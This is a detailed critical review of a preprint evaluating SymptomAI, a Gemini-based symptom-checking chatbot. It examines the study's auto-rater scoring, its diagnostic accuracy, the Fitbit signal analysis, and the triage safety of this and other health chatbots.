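The doctors scored 517 of the 1,228 cases with a usable diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers call the auto-rater, scored all 1,228, so every accuracy figure for the full group is based on its scores.

### How the auto-rater recognises a match

The auto-rater receives a list of possible diagnoses and the diagnosis the participant reported. It returns the position of the reported diagnosis in the list, or indicates that it isn't there. According to the prompt, the "tricky part" is deciding when two different disease names mean the same thing.

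Some examples in the prompt cover abbreviations and typing errors, such as "OA" for osteoarthritis, "atrial fib" for atrial fibrillation, and "golfer elvow" for golfer's elbow. If someone reported two conditions together, such as anxiety and depression, either counts as a match, and the auto-rater uses whichever is higher in the list.

Other examples are harder to settle because one name is more specific than the other, as with "arthritis" and arthritis of the neck, or migraine and a particular type of migraine. If a participant reports "arthritis" and the list contains arthritis of the neck, the provider may have meant the neck or a different joint. The auto-rater can use the conversation to decide, for instance by checking whether the person complained of a stiff neck.

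### Checking it against the doctors

Breda and colleagues compared the auto-rater's decisions with the doctors' on the 517 cases and reported an AUC of 0.866 and an F1 score of 0.918. F1 combines precision, the share of the auto-rater's matches that the doctors also accepted, with recall, the share of the doctors' matches that the auto-rater found.

Here is an invented set of 100 lists that gives almost the same scores:

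| | Doctor says match | Doctor says no match |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-rater says match | 61 | 8 |
| Auto-rater says no match | 3 | 28 |

The auto-rater found 69 matches and the doctor accepted 61 of them, so precision is 61/69, or 88%. The doctor found 64 matches in total, so recall is 61/64, or 95%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either one is low:

*F1* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.917

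F1 ignores the 28 lists that both the doctor and the auto-rater rejected, so it can overstate the auto-rater's accuracy when most lists contain a match. An auto-rater that answered "match" every time would still get an F1 of 0.78 on these 100 lists, but its AUC would be only 0.5, the same as guessing. For yes-or-no ratings, the AUC is the average of the share of the doctor's matches that the auto-rater accepts (95% here) and the share of the doctor's rejections that it also rejects (28 of 36, or 78%). The reported AUC of 0.866 is therefore a better measure of the auto-rater, which is decent but some way from perfect.

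In most of the real disagreements, as in the invented ones, the auto-rater accepted a match that the doctor had rejected, which raises the accuracy figures. In the example, accuracy would be 69% by the auto-rater's scores and 64% by the doctor's. The size of the effect in the study is uncertain, but if doctors had scored all 1,228 cases, the top-5 accuracy would probably have been a few points below 72.6%.

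Breda and colleagues reviewed the disagreements and found that many involved vague diagnoses that could reasonably be scored either way, and that the doctors had made some mistakes. They concluded that they could trust the auto-rater as "a source of truth". Some of its extra matches may have been right. But checking only the disagreements can't reveal cases where the auto-rater and the doctor made the same mistake.

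The check may also overstate the auto-rater's accuracy. The researchers write that the doctors' annotations helped them develop the auto-rater, and they then tested it on the same annotations. If they adjusted the prompt after seeing where it went wrong on these 517 cases, agreement on the other 711 could be lower. They could have avoided this by setting aside about 100 cases for a final test.

The auto-rater may also be biased because it is a Gemini model scoring another Gemini model's output. Matching two disease names leaves less room for bias than rating the quality of a list would, but the auto-rater might match a disease more readily when the wording is typical of Gemini. This matters most when its scores are used to compare the agent's lists with doctors' lists, as they were in part of the study. The researchers could test for this bias with data they already have, because the doctors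 marked matches in all three lists for every case. If the auto-rater wrongly accepted matches more often in the agent's lists than in the doctors' lists, it would be biased.

### Accuracy by type of illness

The first suggestion matched for 530 of the 1,228 people (an overall top-1 accuracy of 43.16%), and at least one of the five suggestions matched for 892 (a top-5 accuracy of 72.64%). None matched for the remaining 336.

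Accuracy varied a lot between types of illness. The researchers had Gemini sort the reported diagnoses into 12 groups. The table shows the highest accuracy figure discussed here and two low ones. The last column gives a 95% interval calculated from the number of people in each group.

| Type of illness | People | Top-5 accuracy | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 77 | 89.61% | 81–95% |
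| Digestive | 87 | 60.92% | 50–70% |
| Endocrine, metabolic and renal | 75 | 60.0% | 49–70% |
| All types | 1,228 | 72.64% | 70–75% |

The gap between mental health and the other two groups is too large to be chance. Providers diagnose anxiety and depression mainly by talking to the patient, so a chatbot has access to much of the same evidence. Mental health also has few common diagnoses, and a list of five has room for both anxiety and depression. The rule about combined diagnoses helps too, because if someone reported both, the list counted as correct if it included either one.

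Endocrine, metabolic and kidney diseases are at the other extreme because diagnosing them often requires blood or urine tests. Tiredness and weight gain could come from an underactive thyroid, but also from poor sleep, depression or a new medicine. Digestive complaints such as bloating and a sore stomach also fit many conditions, and sometimes only a scan or a camera examination can tell them apart.

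Most groups are too small to rank. Only 29 people reported a disease in the infectious group and only five reported cancer, so each cancer case moves that group's accuracy by 20 points. If the agent got three out of five right, its true accuracy on cancers could plausibly be from about 23 to 88%. The study therefore can't establish how often the chatbot would miss a cancer, which many users would care about. The overall figure mostly reflects more ordinary conditions. Muscle, bone and joint problems (248 people) and neurological ones (238) together make up 40% of the cases.

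### The survey panel

The researchers also had the agent make lists for people they hadn't recruited through Fitbit. In January and February 2025, several months before SymptomAI went live, they surveyed 2,052 American adults through Toluna, a company that recruits survey participants. Each participant had been ill in the previous three months, had received a diagnosis, and was paid $4 for taking part. After the researchers removed unusable diagnoses, 1,509 people remained.

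The survey asked people to imagine themselves back when their symptoms were new and they didn't yet know the cause. They first described the illness in their own words, then answered set questions, including how severe the main symptom was, when it occurred, what it felt like and what made it better or worse. Finally, they reported the diagnosis.

None of these people talked to SymptomAI. The researchers rewrote each questionnaire as a chat in which an agent asked the survey questions, and the model wrote its five diagnoses from that chat. Its top-5 accuracy was 77.73% and its top-1 accuracy was 48.77%.

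In the abstract, Breda and colleagues describe the panel data as "1,509 conversations" and write that the data validated that their results generalise beyond people who own wearables. The data do support one of those results, that the model could produce a good list of diagnoses for a broader group of people when given a reasonably complete account of an illness. But the panel data can't show how well SymptomAI would interview those people, because everyone received the questionnaire and no agent chose follow-up questions or had to draw out answers.

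The panel has an advantage over the Fitbit study because it lost far fewer people for lack of a diagnosis. Everyone who qualified for the survey already had one, while only about 9% of Fitbit participants reported a usable diagnosis. The panel was also more balanced by sex and age. Of its 1,509 members, 53% were women and 17% were 70 or older, compared with 77% and 8% of the diagnosed Fitbit participants. But people who sign up for paid online surveys are probably more comfortable with forms than the average patient.

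Hindsight is the bigger problem. Suppose a woman had shingles in December and fills in the survey in January. On the first day, she might have told a doctor that she had pulled a muscle in her back. By January she knows that the burning pain on one side came just before the rash, and she is likely to mention both even if she tries to forget the diagnosis. Hindsight could explain why accuracy was about five points higher on the panel than on the Fitbit conversations, a difference too large to put down to chance. Other possible reasons are that the two groups had quite different illnesses and that the questionnaire left fewer gaps than a chat, which users could abandon after a few words.

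Doctors wrote their own lists for 445 of the panel cases. The researchers chose these cases to include more of the people the Fitbit study lacked. Men made up 71.5% of this group, and a quarter of it was aged 70 or older. The auto-rater scored both the agent's and the doctors' lists. Breda and colleagues describe the results as consistent with the Fitbit study, but give the accuracies only in a chart.

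### Cases that experts wrote

Gemini was more accurate on cases written by experts than on text written by lay people, and text length doesn't explain the difference.

| Material | Cases | Average length in words | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignettes for testing symptom checkers | 50 | 78 | 91.5% |
| Journal case reports | 301 | 1,043 | 81.6% |
| Survey panel | 1,509 | 422 | 77.7% |
| SymptomAI conversations | 1,228 | 748 | 72.6% |

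The model scored highest on the vignettes, which were by far the shortest cases. It also did better on the journal cases than on everyday complaints, even though the journal cases involved diseases that are much harder to diagnose.

Some of that advantage may come from memorisation. Researchers had already published the vignettes, and journals had published their cases with the answers, so Gemini's training data could have included some of them. The private conversations with Fitbit users took place after Gemini was trained, so it can't have memorised those.

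### Figures that changed between versions

The two versions of the preprint give different numbers for several results.

| Result | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio, agent against doctors | 2.47 | 2.56 |
| Top-5 accuracy, Fitbit participants | 75.2% | 72.6% |
| Top-5 accuracy, survey panel | 80.0% | 77.7% |

These changes are small and don't alter any conclusion. The agent's lead over the doctors grew slightly, and both accuracies from the auto-rater fell by two to three points.

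The first version also had a larger discrepancy. In its table by type of illness, the total for the same 1,228 people was 66.9%, more than eight points below the 75.2% elsewhere in the document. The revision has 72.6% in both places. The difference may come from how the base agent was scored, since some of its conversations ended without a list. Counting those as misses would lower the total, and leaving them out or having a model write the missing lists would raise it. Whatever the reason, scoring choices can evidently move this figure by several points, which is more than the statistical uncertainty with 1,228 cases.

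The revision also introduces a mistake. Its main text gives the accuracy as 72.6% on the survey panel and 77.7% on the Fitbit participants, while its tables have the figures the other way round. The tables are almost certainly right, because they list the number of people beside each figure. Someone who reads only the main text will think SymptomAI did better with its own users than with the questionnaires, when it did worse.

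### Who got the better lists

The agent's lists were more accurate for older people than for younger ones, and for women than for men. They were also more accurate for people with advanced degrees and for those who felt confident about understanding medical information or finding it online. Breda and colleagues show the sizes of these differences only in a chart. They suggest that older people describe illness better because they have more experience of it, and that men have had less practice describing symptoms because they see doctors less often.

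Those explanations are plausible but untested. Different groups also have different illnesses. Bladder infections, for example, are much more common in women and fairly easy to recognise from a description, so women could get better lists without describing their symptoms any better than men do. Comparing men and women with the same type of illness would help to show whether the difference comes from their illnesses or their descriptions.

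The researchers pooled the Fitbit participants with the survey panel to compare accuracy by age and sex, which complicates both comparisons. Accuracy was higher on the panel's questionnaires, and about 70% of the people aged 60 or older came from the panel, compared with half of the younger people. That difference alone would give older people an advantage of about one point. Roughly 72% of the men came from the panel but only 46% of the women, yet men still got less accurate lists. The true gap between men and women is therefore probably a little wider than the pooled results suggest.

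The results for education and literacy come from the panel alone. People rated statements about their own abilities on a five-point scale, and the researchers compared those who averaged above 4 with those who averaged 3 or less. Leaving out everyone in between makes the contrast sharper than it would be across the whole population. Only 27 of the 1,509 people had not finished high school.

The direction of these results is still a concern, because people who know little about medicine have the most to gain from a tool that explains their symptoms, and they seem to get the worst lists. Part of the gap may come from the answer key, since someone who struggles with medical terms is more likely to misreport what the doctor said, and the auto-rater would then count a good list as a miss. A good interviewer might also narrow the gap by asking about what the person left out. The panel data can't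 show whether SymptomAI would do that, because nobody interviewed the panel's members.

### What newer models did with the old transcripts

To see whether models newer than Gemini 2.0 Flash would do better, the researchers removed the diagnoses from the transcripts of all 2,737 diagnosed people in the two populations and had newer Gemini models write new lists of diagnoses. They scored these lists with the auto-rater. Newer and larger models did only slightly better.

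These results more likely reflect the limits of the transcripts than an end to progress in diagnosis by chatbot. In the conversation that began with "Fatigue" and "Headache", a newer model still has only the person's twelve words. If it had conducted the interview, it might have asked about weight gain or feeling cold, but nobody asked those questions, so the transcript doesn't contain the answers. Breda and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

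Errors in the reported diagnoses also lower the scores. Together, these limits make the small improvement fairly weak evidence of how well newer models interview people. Its small size is consistent with the study's finding about prompts, where changing how the same model questioned people made far more difference than changing the model did here.

Other tests show a clearer difference between generations. 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* describes an evaluation that took models through a case in stages, from the first list of possible diagnoses to testing and treatment. Gemini 3.0 Flash, Grok 4, GPT-4.5 and Claude 4.5 Opus were in the leading group, while the older Gemini 1.5 Flash was among the weaker models. But the cases were prepared and had answers to select from, so they don't measure interviewing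 either. The models' main reported weakness was at the early, uncertain stage of diagnosis, which is the only stage a symptom checker handles.

A current Gemini model, several generations newer than 2.0, would probably write somewhat better diagnosis lists from the same transcripts. It may well also ask better questions, which could matter more. To measure the effect of its questions, researchers would have to let it interview new participants and wait for their diagnoses.

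## Checking the agent's diagnoses against Fitbit data

The researchers also had Fitbit recordings, which they could use to study everyone, including the large majority who never reported a diagnosis. Breda and colleagues labeled each person with the first condition on their list, then looked for illnesses that accompanied changes in heart rate, breathing, sleep or activity. Researchers call this a phenome-wide association study because it covers as many diseases and traits as possible instead of starting from one.

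At the panel's pace, doctors would have needed almost 7,000 hours to label all 13,917 conversations, which would have been very expensive. The agent's labels cost almost nothing, but many of them must be wrong, since the first condition it listed matched the reported diagnosis in only 43% of the cases that had one. The researchers call the labels a "silver standard", a step below the gold standard of a confirmed diagnosis.

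The agents' prompts contained no Fitbit data, so the labels and the recordings are mostly independent. However, the Fitbit app shows users their resting heart rate, and someone who noticed a jump might have opened the chatbot for that reason or mentioned it in the chat.

### One regression for each illness

The researchers collected daily data from 30 days before each chat to 7 days after it. The total of more than 500,000 days is about 36 per participant out of a possible 38, so either some of those days have missing data or the participants wore their Fitbits unusually consistently.

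The researchers tested nine Fitbit signals. Three concern the heart: resting heart rate, heart rate during non-REM sleep (the stages with less dreaming), and heart rate variability, the variation in time between beats, which tends to fall during illness. The others are breathing rate and skin temperature during sleep, time asleep, time awake during the night, active minutes and daily steps.

For each signal, the researchers calculated two averages per person. The "historic" average covers the period from 30 to 4 days before the chat and serves as that person's baseline. The "recent" average covers the period from three days before the chat to three days after it. Someone with a long-standing heart condition may have unusual values in both periods, while someone with influenza should have them mainly in the recent one.

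The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, for each diagnosis with at least 20 cases. They describe it in words. Written out for one diagnosis and one signal, it would look like this:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × historic + *b*₂ × recent + *b*₃ × age + *b*₄ × gender + *b*₅ × weight

Here *p* is the probability that a person has the label, so *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds. The computer finds the values of *b* that best fit the data. Including age, gender and weight matters because older or heavier people may differ in both heart rate and illnesses.

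Before fitting the model, the researchers standardised each signal by subtracting the average across participants and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how much people typically differ from that average. The odds ratio for the recent period is *e* raised to the power *b*₂, the factor that multiplies the odds of having the label when the recent average rises by one standard deviation and everything else in the equation stays the same.

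Suppose resting heart rate averages 65 beats per minute with a standard deviation of 8, and its odds ratio for influenza is 7 per standard deviation (all assumed figures). Two women of the same age and weight both had a historic average of 65. This week one is still at 65 and the other is at 73, so the second woman's odds of having the influenza label are seven times the first woman's. If the first woman's chance is 1 in 200, the second's is about 1 in 29, so influenza is still an unlikely label for her despite the large odds ratio.

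One standard deviation is also a large change for one person. It measures how much people differ from each other, and a person's resting heart rate usually changes much less than that from week to week. In this example, a rise of 2 beats per minute is a quarter of a standard deviation and would multiply the odds by only about 1.6.

### How many illnesses they tested

At the usual threshold of 0.05, about 10 of 200 illnesses would appear linked to a signal even if none were. Breda and colleagues therefore used the Bonferroni correction (0.05 divided by the number of tests), which gave thresholds from 0.00022 to 0.00026, depending on the signal.

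Dividing 0.05 by these thresholds gives about 190 to 230 diagnoses per signal, well below the "nearly 400 unique conditions" in the abstract. The larger number probably includes every illness category among the labels, since another test in the preprint covers 391 categories. Many of those categories would have had fewer than 20 cases.

The researchers corrected for the number of diagnoses but not for the number of signals or the two periods. This omission is small because, even with nine signals and two periods each, chance alone should produce about one false association in the whole analysis. The minimum of 20 cases is a bigger problem because it is low for an equation with five predictors. Estimates for the rarest labels will be unstable, and those that pass a strict threshold will tend to be too large.

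### What the recordings showed

Most of the significant associations involved respiratory and circulatory illnesses. The respiratory associations appeared mainly in the recent period, as expected for illnesses that had just begun.

The abstract's main example is an odds ratio above 7 for influenza, but Breda and colleagues don't say in the text which Fitbit signal it refers to. They give the odds ratios and their 95% intervals only in a chart. An odds ratio above 1 means that people with the label had higher values of the signal. Steps and heart rate variability usually fall during an infection, so the ratio more likely refers to heart rate, breathing rate or time awake at night.

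The researchers also followed respiratory infections day by day. They grouped the 1,546 people, 11% of all participants, whose first listed condition was a respiratory infection. They left out hay fever and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease because these aren't infections. For this group and for everyone else, they compared each day's average with a baseline from 30 to 15 days before the chat. Ending the baseline that early helps keep the first days of an illness out of it.

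The infected group's signals moved away from the baseline in the days before the chat, and the changes were largest around the day of the chat. Time awake at night peaked on that day, so the researchers suggest that poor sleep may be a main reason people look for medical advice. That is possible, but people probably also open a symptom checker when they feel worst, and they sleep badly then too.

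The study didn't show that the changes in heart rate and heart rate variability began before symptoms did, though Breda and colleagues describe them as possible early warning signs. The charts count days from the chat, and people often wait before asking for advice. Someone who gets a sore throat on Monday and opens the chatbot on Thursday will have three days of unusual readings "before" the chat, all of them after the first symptom. Emma Chen, Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol therefore claim more than the study showed when they write in *Week 266* of the newsletter Doctor Penguin that the changes "preceded symptom onset".

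Lining up the Fitbit recordings by the date symptoms began would show, at least roughly, whether heart rates rose before people felt anything. Many transcripts contain that date because several of the agents asked when the symptoms had started.

The regression is even less informative about early warning, because four of the seven days in its recent period fall on or after the day of the chat. The chat could also have affected activity on those days, since someone told they probably have influenza may cancel a run. That would strengthen the link between the diagnosis and low activity even if the diagnosis were wrong.

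### Ill, but with what?

In the July announcement, Breda and colleagues present the agreement with Fitbit data as further evidence of SymptomAI's performance. Later in the post, they write more cautiously that the agreement fits the symptoms people reported, which is a much easier claim to defend.

Suppose 200 people tell the agent they have fever, cough and aching muscles. Eighty have influenza, 70 have COVID-19 and 50 have other viruses. The agent ranks influenza first for all of them, so it is right for 40%. Nearly all 200 have a raised heart rate and poor sleep, so the influenza label will be strongly associated with both. Laboratory tests that correctly identified the 80 influenza cases might show an association of about the same size.

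Wrong labels normally weaken an association by mixing unaffected people into the group, but that doesn't happen here because the people wrongly labelled with influenza mostly have another infection with the same effects on the body. Searching the transcripts for the word "fever" would probably have found a similar pattern without diagnosing anyone.

Research on vaccines shows how unspecific the signals are. According to JUCM, an urgent care journal, researchers used a smart ring, a smart watch and a smart shirt to monitor 55 healthy adults before and after giving them an influenza vaccine made from a live, weakened virus. AI models could detect early inflammation from the recordings. The vaccine was a stand-in for a real infection, so the devices were evidently picking up the body's immune response, which many different germs provoke.

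The Fitbit data show that people who described respiratory infections were, on average, physically unwell at the time. This is useful to know because some participants may have made up their symptoms. It also suggests that the agent was at least recognising infections as infections, though that is easy when someone reports a runny nose and a temperature.

A harder test would compare people with similar symptoms. Colds and hay fever both cause sneezing and a runny nose, but only a cold should cause much of an immune response to a virus. If heart rates were raised in people the agent labelled with a cold but not in those it labelled with hay fever, the agent would have separated two conditions that are easy to confuse. The published comparison groups hay fever cases with everyone else, including people with sore knees or anxiety.

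The researchers could also have repeated the analysis with the diagnoses that participants reported. Of the 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis, 153 had a respiratory illness. That group includes conditions such as asthma, so it may contain too few influenza cases for a separate regression, but it should be large enough for a day-by-day chart of respiratory infections. If the pattern were just as strong for people with wrong labels as for those with correct ones, the Fitbit recordings would be of little use for checking the agent's diagnoses. Breda and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

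Laboratory tests would be better still. The Reagan-Udall Foundation lists a completed study from the 2023–2024 influenza season that paired wearable data and reported symptoms with PCR tests, which detect a virus's genetic material. It covered influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus, including infections without symptoms. With labels like these, researchers can test whether watch data can be used to distinguish one virus from another, or only ill people from well ones.

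For some purposes, the exact virus doesn't matter. In *Harnessing wearable device data to improve state-level real-time surveillance of influenza-like illness*, Radin, Wineinger and colleagues started with data from 200,000 Fitbit users and looked for signs of seasonal infections in their heart rates and sleep. A health department can use such data to see whether more people are falling ill this week, without diagnosing anyone. SymptomAI's labels might also help, since a rough label such as "respiratory infection" would be enough.

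### Season and skin temperature

The study ran from June to April. Most influenza cases would have come in winter, while the comparison group's chats were spread across the whole period. People walk less in January than in June, and the regression doesn't adjust for the date, so an influenza diagnosis could be associated with low step counts partly because of the weather.

The historic average removes much of this problem, because a person who chats in January is compared with their own readings from December. It can't remove the effects of short disruptions, such as when someone who catches influenza at Christmas is also travelling, drinking more and sleeping in an unfamiliar bed, all of which can affect the recordings. Comparing each infected person with people who chatted in the same week about something else, such as back pain, would correct for most of these effects. Season is unlikely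 to explain an odds ratio of 7, but it could easily distort the smaller ones.

Breda and colleagues report skin temperature inconsistently. In the methods, they write that it had no significant associations and that they left it out of the results. In the discussion, they list it among the notable changes before a chat, as does the July announcement. Both statements could be true if the daily charts show a rise that the regression didn't confirm. But the researchers didn't test the daily charts for significance, so any rise in them isn't an established finding.

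Temperature surprisingly didn't stand out, even though influenza usually causes fever. Oura's *Utilizing Wearable Device Data for Syndromic Surveillance*, a research summary from the smart ring maker, describes a model that combined skin temperature with heart rate and sleep to tell days with a self-reported fever from days without one, with an AUC of 0.85. The Fitbit analysis may have had too little temperature data, or the wrist may be a worse place to measure temperature than a finger.

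### Letting the watch start the conversation

Breda and colleagues propose that a wearable could start a SymptomAI chat when its signals suggest an infection, before the person thinks to ask for advice. They hope earlier treatment or staying at home would reduce the spread of disease.

Google already has some of the parts for a product. Eadicicco (2026), in *Google's plan to win the AI health race*, describes a Google Health app that is due to replace the Fitbit app from 19 May. The app has an AI coach that points out trends in sleep and exercise, and a chatbot for questions about a user's fitness and medical data. SymptomAI itself remains a research prototype, and Google does not commit in the preprint to turning it into a product.

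The usefulness of such prompts would depend heavily on how common infections are. The table uses invented rates for 10,000 wearers. On any given day, the watch prompts 40% of wearers who have a new infection and 5% of those who don't, which is roughly what a detector with an AUC of 0.85 might achieve.

| Wearers with a new infection | Correct prompts | False prompts | Share of prompts that are correct |
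|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (severe winter outbreak) | 200 | 475 | 30% |
| 1% (ordinary winter) | 40 | 495 | 7% |
| 0.2% (quiet period) | 8 | 499 | 2% |

The number of false prompts hardly changes, because nearly everyone is well in all three rows, while the number of correct ones falls from 200 to 8. The 0.2% rate in the last row is plausible, since people reported a fever on the same share of days in the data that Oura summarises (724 of about 343,000).

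A healthy wearer would get a false prompt about every 20 days. A stricter threshold would reduce false prompts but miss more infections. If the watch prompted only 1% of healthy wearers and 20% of infected ones, 17% of prompts would be correct in an ordinary winter. Turning prompts on only during local outbreaks seems more promising, because they are most often correct then.

A false prompt may do little harm if it only asks how someone is feeling. A person who feels fine can dismiss it, though they may get tired of doing so. But a symptom interview needs symptoms, so the agent has nothing to ask about if the watch data reveal an infection before the person notices anything wrong. Someone who already has a fever and a cough has little need for a watch to detect the illness.

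The prompts would be most useful for people with mild symptoms that they would otherwise ignore. An older person with a slight cough might learn that it is worth getting tested today, while antiviral drugs for influenza still work well. But these people would have less to report than the study's participants, who felt bad enough, or were curious enough, to open the chatbot themselves, so SymptomAI's accuracy could be quite different from the 72.6% in the study. Five possible diagnoses are also a lot to give someone who is only a bit tired after a late night.

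## Judging harm, urgency advice and readiness for use

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her left calf has been sore and slightly swollen since a long flight. The chatbot lists a muscle strain, a cramp, a cyst behind the knee, a blood clot in a deep vein and a skin infection. She has a clot, so the list counts as correct for top-5 accuracy, whatever the chatbot advises her to do. If it advises her to rest the leg and see a doctor if it still hurts in two weeks, part of the clot may break off and travel to her lungs. If it advises her to have the leg checked today, she will probably get an ultrasound and start treatment by the evening.

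Triage means deciding how soon someone needs care, and where. Undertriage means advising less urgent care than a person needs, as in the two-week advice to this woman. Overtriage means advising more urgent care than necessary, such as sending someone with a cold to an emergency department. Undertriage is usually more dangerous, but overtriage wastes time and money, and someone sent to hospital needlessly may ignore the next warning.

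How urgently someone should seek care depends on what could be wrong as well as what turns out to be wrong. Most people with a sore calf after a flight don't have a clot, but a same-day check is good advice for anyone whose leg is also swollen. A chatbot could leave a clot off its list of possible diagnoses and still keep a patient safe by sending them to a doctor that day for a suspected skin infection. Researchers therefore have to score diagnostic accuracy and triage accuracy separately.

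### What the doctors rated

The doctors who ranked the lists also rated SymptomAI's list for appropriateness, from 1 to 5, and for completeness. After seeing the reported diagnosis, they judged whether using SymptomAI could have caused harm, how likely the harm was and how severe it would be.

Breda and colleagues summarise these ratings in a chart and give no harm rate in the text. Only one of the chart's eight panels covers harm, showing the share of responses that doctors rated "harmful". No panel shows how likely or severe the harm was, although an unnecessary blood test and a missed heart attack are very different harms. The doctors also judged whether the medical information in each conversation was appropriate given the reported diagnosis. Those judgements are the closest thing to an assessment of the advice, but they are missing from the chart too.

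Even if the doctors had found no harmful conversations among the 517, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170. At that rate, about 80 of the 13,917 participants would have had one.

The doctors rated only SymptomAI for harm, appropriateness and completeness. An average appropriateness score of 4 out of 5, for example, would be hard to interpret without knowing how a colleague's list would have been rated. Each case also had only one rater, which matters more for harm than for matching disease names because harm is largely a matter of judgement.

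### The people most at risk were the least likely to be counted

The study didn't measure whether the agents' advice on urgency was right, how many emergencies they missed or what people did after the chat. The harm ratings can't fill this gap, because they cover only people who saw a provider and reported a diagnosis.

The reviewed conversations probably leave out many of the people whom bad advice would have hurt most. People the chatbot wrongly reassured might stay at home and have no diagnosis to report, and those in intensive care are unlikely to answer a notification from the Fitbit app.

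Few of the 517 people are likely to have had an emergency. If 2% needed care within hours, that would be about ten people. Even if the agents had sent all ten to hospital, their true rate of missed emergencies could be as high as one in four.

The prompts also raise concern. Four of them put the notice about urgent care after the final list, and none includes an instruction to stop the interview in an emergency. Someone who reports a drooping face and slurred speech could get several rounds of questions about what makes the symptoms better or worse before any advice to call an ambulance. The live-list agent would probably have named a stroke in its first reply, and the others may have interrupted the interview despite their instructions. The researchers don't report testing this, though a few dozen scripted emergencies would have been enough.

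### How other chatbots judge urgency

Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested triage in ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for health questions. They used 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, which gave 960 responses. Three physicians had independently sorted the cases into four levels, from non-urgent to emergency. The chatbot rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than the physicians had and 65% of the non-urgent cases as more urgent, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians article *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. It did well on the two middle levels.

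ChatGPT Health recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours for a patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that needs emergency hospital treatment. It gave the same advice to a patient whose breathing was about to fail.

Some of this pattern comes from the scale, which has no level above emergency or below non-urgent, so errors on emergencies can only be undertriage and errors on non-urgent cases can only be overtriage. There were also only 60 distinct cases, far fewer than 960. If a quarter were emergencies, the 52% would be based on about 15 cases, and a few difficult ones could change it a lot. Still, a chatbot that recommends waiting a day or two with ketoacidosis has a serious problem, whatever the exact percentage.

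In the test, ChatGPT Health was also less likely to offer crisis help to people with suicidal thoughts when they had identified a method of harming themselves, even though having a method in mind is a sign of greater danger. SymptomAI was most accurate in mental health, at about 90%, but a chatbot can correctly list depression without detecting that someone is in danger. None of SymptomAI's five prompts mentions suicide or self-harm.

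ChatGPT Health is a different system, so its error rates can't be applied to SymptomAI. A closer comparison is the Personal Health Assistant, a chatbot that interviews people about their symptoms and can list five possible conditions. Verily, a health company that began as a Google project, makes the chatbot, but the tested version ran on a small OpenAI model. Patwardhan (2026) tested it on 772 invented cases in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*. Patwardhan cites SymptomAI as evidence that asking questions improves diagnosis, but argues that the most immediate safety question for such tools is whether they recommend the right level of care.

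The Verily team built the cases from a handbook that nurses use for telephone triage. A second AI system played each patient and gave information only when the chatbot asked for it. Five physicians reviewed each case without seeing the chatbot's answer and chose between immediate care, a non-urgent appointment and self-care. Their most common choice counted as the correct answer, and ties normally went to the more urgent level.

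| Error | Cases | Rate | Limit set in advance | Rate where all physicians agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent case, advice not urgent enough | 28 of 406 | 6.9% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Non-urgent case, sent to self-care | 56 of 305 | 18.4% | 15% | 4.3% |
| Advice more urgent than necessary | 40 of 364 | 11.0% | 30% | 1.0% |

The chatbot passed the test for overtriage but failed the tests for both kinds of undertriage. The standard was strict because the whole 95% confidence interval had to be below the limit. To pass the test for urgent cases, the chatbot could have undertriaged at most about 11 of the 406.

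Most of the errors came in cases where the physicians disagreed. They were unanimous on 312 of the urgent cases, and the chatbot undertriaged only three of those. Among the other 94 urgent cases, it undertriaged 25, or 27%. Overall, the physicians agreed unanimously on just over half of the cases, and on only 5 of the 59 self-care cases. If several doctors often disagree about urgency, SymptomAI's harm ratings must depend quite heavily on which doctor did the rating, because only one doctor rated each case.

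The Verily study also shows that a chatbot can suggest appropriate diagnoses and still give poor triage advice. The chatbot listed possible conditions only when it didn't recommend immediate care, which happened in 377 cases. In 376 of them, most of the physicians agreed that the list included at least one appropriate condition. Yet in 84 of the 377 cases, or 22%, the chatbot recommended too little care. A study that looked only at the lists would have found almost nothing wrong. Including one appropriate condition is an easy standard to meet, however, and the physicians saw the chatbot's list before judging it, which probably made them more generous.

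The chatbot may do worse with real users. Its simulated patients answered its questions, unlike the SymptomAI participant with fatigue who ignored five in a row. More than half of the cases were urgent, a far higher share than among people who open an app because they feel slightly unwell. If 1% of SymptomAI's 13,917 participants had needed urgent care, about ten of those 139 people would have received advice that wasn't urgent enough at the Verily chatbot's error rate.

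### What people do with the advice

Good advice helps only if people follow it. *From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) studied whether they do at CUF, Portugal's largest private healthcare network, whose app includes a symptom checker from Ada Health. Before the symptom assessment, and again after reading its results, users stated what care they planned to seek. The researchers then looked for visits in CUF's health records over the next 14 days and emailed a survey to users who had none.

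A third of the participants changed their plan immediately after reading the results, and the share who were unsure what to do fell from 12.6% to 5.0%. The table compares the original plans of 717 people with what they did.

| Type of care | Planned before the assessment | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 16.3% | 42.1% |
| Specialist | 49.7% | 29.8% |
| Emergency care | 13.4% | 21.2% |
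| Home or pharmacist | 7.7% | 6.8% |
| Not sure | 13.0% | |

The biggest change was from specialists to primary care, which Ada recommended to about three-quarters of users. In their abstract, Cotte and colleagues highlight people who avoided the emergency department. Of the 96 who had planned to go there, 38.5% chose a less urgent form of care, and clinicians judged this appropriate in 27 of the 29 cases they could rate. But emergency visits rose overall, from 96 planned to 152 made. The rise could be good if the additional visits were necessary.

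Three physicians who didn't know what Ada had recommended also judged which level of care each person needed. Among 382 people who didn't go to an emergency department, 29.8% had an appropriate plan before using Ada and 64.4% ended up with appropriate care. This large improvement is hard to attribute to the symptom checker's advice, because in a slightly smaller group, the share with an appropriate plan rose only from 30.0% to 35.3% after people read the results.

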